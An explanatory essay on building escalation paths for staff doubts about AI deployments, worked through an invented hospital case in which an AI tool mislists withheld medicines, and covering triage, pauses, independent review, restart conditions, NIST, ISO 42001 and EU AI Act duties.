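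A safe outcome doesn't prove a doubt wrong. Scolese and O'Connor thought the danger was too high to accept, but they never claimed that the shuttle would probably be lost. If the chance of disaster was one in 100, they would have been right about the danger, and the flight would still have gone well 99 times out of 100.

The history of the foam illustrates this. Investigators know of seven shuttle flights, including Columbia's last, on which foam came off the same part of the tank. An engineer who had asked for photographs each time would have found no fatal damage on six of them, and managers might well have stopped listening by the seventh. Under the invented figures used earlier, the photographs were worth taking at any risk above 0.1 per cent, so all seven requests would have been justified.

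## Designing an escalation path, from first doubt to restart

Engineers wanted photographs of Columbia but had no authority to order them, and the managers with that authority had a schedule to keep. An organisation can avoid this by agreeing in advance who orders a check, how soon, and what stops in the meantime. Suppose a hospital has done so. The events and figures in its case are invented.

On two of the hospital's 20 wards, doctors have used an AI tool for 13 weeks to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which medicines to take. Next Monday the hospital will extend the tool to the other 18. Doctors check and sign every draft, and have so far signed 94 per cent without changing anything. The hospital cites that figure in its safety case to support the claim that the medication lists are as accurate as the ones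 doctors write themselves.

A pharmacist on the trial wards feels that the lists read wrongly. She has no count of errors and can't say what is wrong.

### A short form and a private conversation

On Monday morning she fills in a form, which takes five minutes. It has space for what she noticed, which patients it could affect and when it could start to matter. She can answer "How sure are you?" with "I am not sure", and she doesn't have to give a probability or propose a solution. People often keep quiet because they think they need data first, so the form doesn't require any. She writes that the lists look too tidy and that the launch is in a week. She then gets the name of the person who will handle her doubt and the deadline for their reply.

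That afternoon she talks to a medication safety specialist who has no part in the launch. Their conversation stays private unless she agrees to share it or a patient is in danger. The specialist asks for the oddest list she can remember, and they compare it with the patient's prescribing record. A doctor had stopped the patient's blood-pressure tablets because of a kidney injury, to be restarted only after a blood test, but the summary lists them as a current medicine. The specialist phones the patient's family doctor at once, since correcting a known error needn't wait for a procedure.

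One faulty summary could be an accident, but it suggests what to look for. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished document with no trace of doubt. The paper doesn't estimate how common this is. Uncertainty laundering would explain why an experienced pharmacist finds a medication list too tidy, because real prescribing records are full of conditions and changes of mind.

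### Triage and the size of the pause

The hospital's clinical safety officer, or a deputy, must triage the doubt by noon on Tuesday. The officer decides how serious the harm could be, how soon it could happen, and what the hospital should stop while somebody checks whether the pharmacist is right. If nobody has answered by noon, the hospital switches off the medication lists and postpones the extension by default, just as Toyota's assembly line stops when a pull of the andon cord goes unanswered.

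Pausing the tool on one ward would suit a doubt about local conditions, such as weight-based dosing on a children's ward. Delaying the whole launch would make sense if nobody could tell which part of the tool was at fault. The pharmacist's doubt is about one feature that every ward would use.

The formula from the example of 100 launches can help the officer choose. Suppose that switching off the medication lists causes one unit of disruption, delaying the entire extension causes ten, and spreading a serious fault to every ward would cause 40. Suppose also that a review would find such a fault half the time. Switching off the lists is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent, or 1 / (0.5 × 40), and delaying everything is worthwhile only if it is above 50 per cent. The officer can't put an exact figure on that chance, but an experienced pharmacist's doubt, backed by one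 confirmed example, probably puts it between 5 and 50 per cent. The officer therefore switches off the lists on the trial wards, bars them from the other 18, and keeps the launch date.

This order has to change what the software can do. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, with an effective gate, which ties the decision to a point of enforcement. An email to the project team would be advisory and might not stop an automatic rollout on Monday. The hospital therefore blocks the feature in the system that releases software to the wards. Staff have rehearsed this so that they find any fault in the block before they need it.

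Doctors go back to writing the lists themselves. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, guidance on AI in healthcare, advises hospitals to define such a "safe state" beforehand. The hospital chooses a version the guidance calls "hot standby", in which the AI system keeps running without being in charge, so the tool continues to draft lists that only reviewers can see. The guidance mainly covers systems that help manage treatment, such as insulin infusions, but a drafting tool can use the same arrangement to produce evidence without putting patients at risk.

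### A reviewer with no stake in the launch

The reviewer is a pharmacist from a neighbouring hospital. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review may exist only in name if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The hospital therefore gives her an assistant, two days without other duties, both the original drafts and the signed versions, and the right to question the supplier.

The trial wards discharged 520 patients in 13 weeks, and doctors had withheld a medicine from 78 of them. The reviewer examined those 78 summaries and found that 12 listed the withheld medicine as current. If these were the only errors, a random sample of 60 summaries would have missed all of them nearly a quarter of the time. The pharmacist's doubt was imprecise, but it led the reviewer to a much better sample.

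Doctors make mistakes too, so the reviewer also checks 78 similar patients from before the trial and finds the same error in 3 of their summaries. For patients like these, the tool with a doctor's check made this error about four times as often as doctors alone. The whole hospital discharges 400 patients a week, so with the extension about nine patients a week would have gone home with a misleading list, compared with about two before.

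Doctors had signed all 12 faulty drafts, so the 94 per cent figure in the safety case measures how often doctors accepted the drafts and is weak evidence that the drafts were right. Staff contact the other 11 patients and their family doctors on Thursday evening.

If the reviewer had found no errors in the 78, the hospital still couldn't have ruled out a fault. The true error rate could have been as high as almost 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is about the same as the doctors' own rate, so the hospital could reasonably have switched the lists back on and kept sampling them.

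### The answer and the appeal

On Friday the medical director, who is the decision owner, sends the pharmacist a one-page answer. The lists will stay off, and the rest of the tool will go live on Monday because it saves doctors time and nobody has found a fault in it. He would reconsider if anyone found a similar error elsewhere in the summaries.

The pharmacist appeals because she suspects the same problem in the tool's allergy sections, which it drafts from the same records. Following NASA's procedure for dissent, she and the medical director write down which facts they agree on and where they differ. The chief nurse, who doesn't report to the director and has no part in the launch, hears the appeal. When an appeal concerns something nobody has checked, the hospital's rules delay the launch for up to two working days.

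The chief nurse has the reviewer check 50 allergy sections, and the reviewer finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, so ward pharmacists will check ten sections a week for the first month. The tool goes live on Wednesday without its medication lists. The pharmacist's second doubt was a false alarm that delayed the launch by two days. Colleagues who were grateful to her on Friday may now be irritated, but the hospital owes her the same treatment whether her doubts prove right or wrong.

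### Conditions for restarting

A pause without restart conditions can drift into permanent withdrawal, or end when people get tired of it. The officer set provisional conditions on Tuesday, and the medical director made them precise after the review:

1. The supplier explains the fault and delivers a correction.
2. The corrected tool drafts lists, unseen by ward doctors, for 100 consecutive patients with a withheld medicine. It gets that medicine wrong for no more than three.
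3. The reviewer does the counting, without the supplier.
4. The pharmacist has a chance to comment, and the medical director then signs the restart.

A tool that still mishandled 8 per cent of these patients would have about a 4 per cent chance of passing the count, while one that mishandled 1 per cent would have a 98 per cent chance. About 60 suitable patients leave the hospital each week, so the count takes less than two weeks. The pharmacist can comment on the restart but can't block it.

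York's guidance also recommends soft limits, which warn that people may soon have to take over, and hard limits, which the system must never exceed. The hospital sets a soft limit of two misplaced medicines in a week, which reopens the review. If even one list tells a patient to resume a drug after an allergic reaction, that breaches a hard limit and the hospital switches the lists off again. The supplier needs three weeks to correct the system, and the lists return in the sixth week, starting on four wards.

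### How the safety record changes

The hospital adds an entry to the safety case at each stage, so a later reader can see when its confidence changed and why:

| When | What the hospital records | Claim that the medication lists are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The pharmacist's own words, including "I am not sure" | Under question |
| Monday afternoon, with her consent | One faulty summary, and a defeater: doctors may sign drafts without noticing errors | Unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater |
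| Tuesday | The triage decision, the size of the pause and the provisional restart conditions | Not in use for any decision |
| Thursday | The sampling method and the results: 12 of 78 with the tool, 3 of 78 without | False for patients with a withheld medicine |
| Friday | The medical director's decision and reasons | Replaced by a claim about the summaries without their lists |
| Following Wednesday | The appeal, the allergy check and the plan for weekly samples | Unchanged, with a separate claim about allergies |
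| Sixth week | The supplier's explanation, the count of 100 patients and the medical director's signature | Restored, with new evidence and limits |

The record also needs to name who is responsible. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose that a safety case show who is responsible for each important decision, action or omission. They find that the usual project charts of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed are too crude for AI systems with long supply chains. Omissions matter particularly in an escalation path because doubts are easily lost when nobody acts on them. The hospital's record names the clinical safety officer as responsible if nobody triages a doubt on time.

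### Possible outcomes and their owners

The medical director didn't have to choose between launching everything and cancelling it. The hospital's procedure allows five outcomes:

| Outcome | When it fits | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The review finds the tool at least as accurate as doctors | Medical director |
| Proceed with limits | The fault affects a part that staff can switch off | Medical director, with ward managers enforcing the limits |
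| Gather evidence | A check can finish before anyone is at risk | Reviewer, to a deadline set by the clinical safety officer |
| Pause | Patients could come to harm during the check | Clinical safety officer for up to five working days, then the medical director |
| Withdraw | The supplier can't correct a serious fault | Medical director, who informs the board |

Of the five options, "gather evidence" is the easiest to abuse, because a manager can order a study and launch before it finishes. It needs a date on which the owner must choose one of the other four. Any doctor can also ignore a draft and write the summary unaided. That protects one patient, but the hospital learns nothing unless the doctor reports the reason.

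### What the hospital owes the pharmacist

The form, the conversation and the reviewer's questions take the pharmacist about six hours. The hospital counts this time as work and pays another pharmacist to cover her ward. Without cover, she would catch up in the evening or her colleagues would do her work, and they might resent her doubt before anyone knew whether it was justified.

Experts also help her state her doubt. The specialist helped her turn "too tidy" into a question about withheld medicines, and a statistician could advise on how many summaries to check to answer it. Neither should make the doubt sound stronger than she thinks it is. She hears the result of each stage the same day, including any that counts against her doubt, and later learns that the lists are back in use.

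Someone outside both the pharmacy and the project talks to her one month, six months and a year after the case closes. They compare her shifts, training and appraisal with her own from previous years and with her colleagues'. In England, a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian could do this. A single early check could miss later retaliation, such as a bad annual appraisal ten months on. The specialist who helped her gets the same checks.

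The doctors who signed the 12 faulty lists need protection too. Ryan and colleagues describe how a clinician can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for AI output they did not create and may not have understood well enough to correct. They distinguish being answerable, or having to explain one's actions, from deserving blame. The hospital should ask the doctors why the errors were hard to notice. If it disciplined them instead, the next doctor to suspect a fault would have a reason to keep quiet. The pharmacist herself may have dispensed medicines for some of those patients.

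### What standards and official guidance ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. According to Aviso Consultancy's *Reporting of concerns*, one of its controls requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system, throughout the system's life. The pharmacist's form would fit this requirement, whether she used it during the trial or three years later. But the control's wording doesn't set a deadline for an answer or give anyone the right to pause anything. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* adds that organisations must justify including or excluding any control, so a firm could omit this one if it could defend doing so.

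The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is also voluntary. It describes results for organisations to achieve and leaves the procedure to them. Several parts apply directly to the hospital:

- Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of deployment (Govern 2.3), and somebody determines whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1).
- Regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system (Measure 1.3).
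- The organisation documents risks that it can't measure (Measure 1.1) and considers how to track risks for which no good metric exists (Measure 3.2).
- End users can report problems and appeal the system's outcomes (Measure 3.3).

The provisions on risks that have no metric are the most useful to someone with an unexplained doubt, because they give the hospital a reason to record the doubt before anyone has counted errors.

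The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, is guidance for public bodies. Its questions cover whether whistleblower policies exist, whether the organisation encourages people to raise concerns, and how it treats those concerns. The toolkit includes end users in the risk management team and calls for continual reassessment, so a pharmacist could raise a doubt in an ordinary meeting. Teams score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. If the risk the pharmacist raised had an impact of 4, it would score 4 with a likelihood below 5 per cent and 8 with a likelihood between 5 and 20 per cent. On Monday she couldn't have said which likelihood was right, and a wrong guess would have halved or doubled the risk's priority.

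The toolkit and NIST both list four main responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Each response depends on somebody already understanding the risk. Neither list includes gathering evidence, although both documents call elsewhere for continuing assessment. An organisation that copies the four options into its own form should add "gather evidence" as a fifth.

### The duty to suspend use under the EU AI Act

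The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation must suspend its use of such a system when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which supervises product safety, without undue delay.

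A product presents a risk under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) if it could do harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedure at National Level for Dealing with AI Systems Presenting a Risk* uses this definition from product law but limits it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

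The duty doesn't require proof. A "reason to consider" that use "may" create a risk is enough. By Thursday, with 12 faulty lists, the hospital would clearly have had such a reason. Whether it had one on Monday morning is harder to judge. The pharmacist's lawyer could argue that a professional's considered doubt about medicines is a reason in itself, and the hospital's lawyer could reply that nobody can call a harm unacceptable before knowing what it is. The supplier might add that the lists were safe as long as doctors checked them as instructed, but it is reasonably foreseeable that busy doctors will sign a tidy draft without checking it.

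The Act requires the organisation to suspend the system and doesn't mention switching off one feature. If the duty applied and the hospital switched off only that feature, it would need good grounds for thinking the rest of the tool presented no risk. The duty could also discourage record-keeping, because a written doubt is evidence that the hospital had a reason to act. But the hospital would still have that reason if it left the doubt out of the file, and the omission would look much worse if the pharmacist later gave evidence.

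The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give those people the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The AI Act gives none of this to a pharmacist who isn't an assigned overseer. Neither article entitles a person with a doubt to an answer, and Article 26 sets no conditions for restarting the system.

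None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them as follows:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.
- A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

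A private hospital that kept using an older, unchanged system might therefore never come under the duty to suspend it.

The summary tool may not count as high-risk. The 2026 regulation's definition of a safety component excludes systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient. The tool could still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification, which would depend largely on what the supplier intended it to do. A hospital has good reason to adopt the duty voluntarily, because a wrong medication list is equally dangerous whether or not the tool is classed as high-risk.

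### Measuring whether the path works

Suppose that the hospital launches eight AI systems or major updates in a year and receives 24 doubts. Any of the obvious measures could give its board false comfort:

| Measure | Encouraging result | What could be behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts per launch | A fall from five to three | Staff have given up raising doubts |
| Time to answer | A median of two days | The figure leaves out doubts still waiting for an answer |
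| Share of doubts that changed a decision | A rise from 20 to 60 per cent | Staff raise only the doubts they can prove |
| Later faults that someone had doubted | Three out of four | Staff have doubts about nearly every launch |
| Staff who had a doubt and stayed silent | 10 per cent in a survey | Those who distrust the hospital didn't reply |

A median answer time of two days might cover only the 18 doubts that were answered, while the other six have been waiting for more than a month. Reporting the age of the oldest open doubt would show this delay. Managers can also shorten the answer time by replying "no action needed" within an hour, so somebody should read a sample of the answers.

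If staff had doubts about six of the eight launches, doubting three of the four that later developed faults is no better than chance, because six launches picked at random would include three of the faulty ones on average. The hospital therefore has to count doubts about sound launches too. It should count only doubts recorded before the fault appeared, since people easily come to believe that they suspected it all along. With four faults a year, one more or one fewer changes the result a great deal, so the board should look at several years together.

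The survey result is the least certain. If the hospital asks 200 people and 60 reply, six of whom say they kept a doubt to themselves, the rate is 10 per cent among those who replied but could be anywhere from 3 to 73 per cent among all 200. Interviews after a fault can help narrow this range.

Rehearsals avoid some of these problems. With the medical director's agreement, somebody could submit an invented doubt once a quarter and record how long triage takes and whether the software switch works. York's guidance similarly recommends simulations and dry runs for handing control back to clinicians. A rehearsal tests whether the escalation process works, but can't show whether a nervous pharmacist would use it.

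### A small firm with a bought system

A recruitment agency with 12 employees that buys a tool for ranking job applications could cover most of the escalation path with a shared log, a deputy for when the owner is away, and a rule that the owner answers by the next working day. It doesn't need a triage team. Pausing the tool is fairly easy, because staff can go back to reading applications themselves.

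Independence is the difficult part because the owner chose the tool, pays for it and employs everyone who might doubt it. The agency could agree in advance on an outside adviser to review doubts and hear appeals. The supplier knows the system best but has a stake in the outcome, so it should provide evidence but not make the decision. The contract needs to let the agency switch the tool off without penalty, obtain its logs and get a reply from the supplier within a few days.

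The agency should pass on even mild doubts to the supplier. If one recruiter at each of 30 agencies finds the rankings odd, no agency has much evidence, but the supplier can see a pattern. Because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, the duty to suspend will probably apply to agencies in the EU from December 2027, at least for tools that are new or significantly changed by then.

### A frontier developer

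A company that builds the most advanced models has more staff to run an escalation path but less time. If it releases updates every few weeks, triage within a working day may be too slow, so it needs someone on call who can hold a release at any hour. The hold should be built into the release software so that a launch can't proceed while a triage decision is pending.

An AI developer also has more levels of pause available. It can limit an update to volunteers, remove the model's internet access, stop internal use or halt training. A model may be writing code inside the company with broad permissions long before its public release, so the form should include a field for where the model is already running.

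The private conversation can work much as it does at the hospital, and Anthropic already lets employees inquire informally about possible violations of its rules. Independent review is harder because few outsiders know the models, so the company should appoint its reviewers before a doubt arises. Appeals could go to the board's safety committee before the launch, with a short deadline.

Restart conditions may be the hardest part to write. Unlike the hospital, which could count medicines, a developer can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. It could instead require evidence about the specific doubt, such as an explanation of the odd behaviour and a new test that the old model fails and the corrected one passes.
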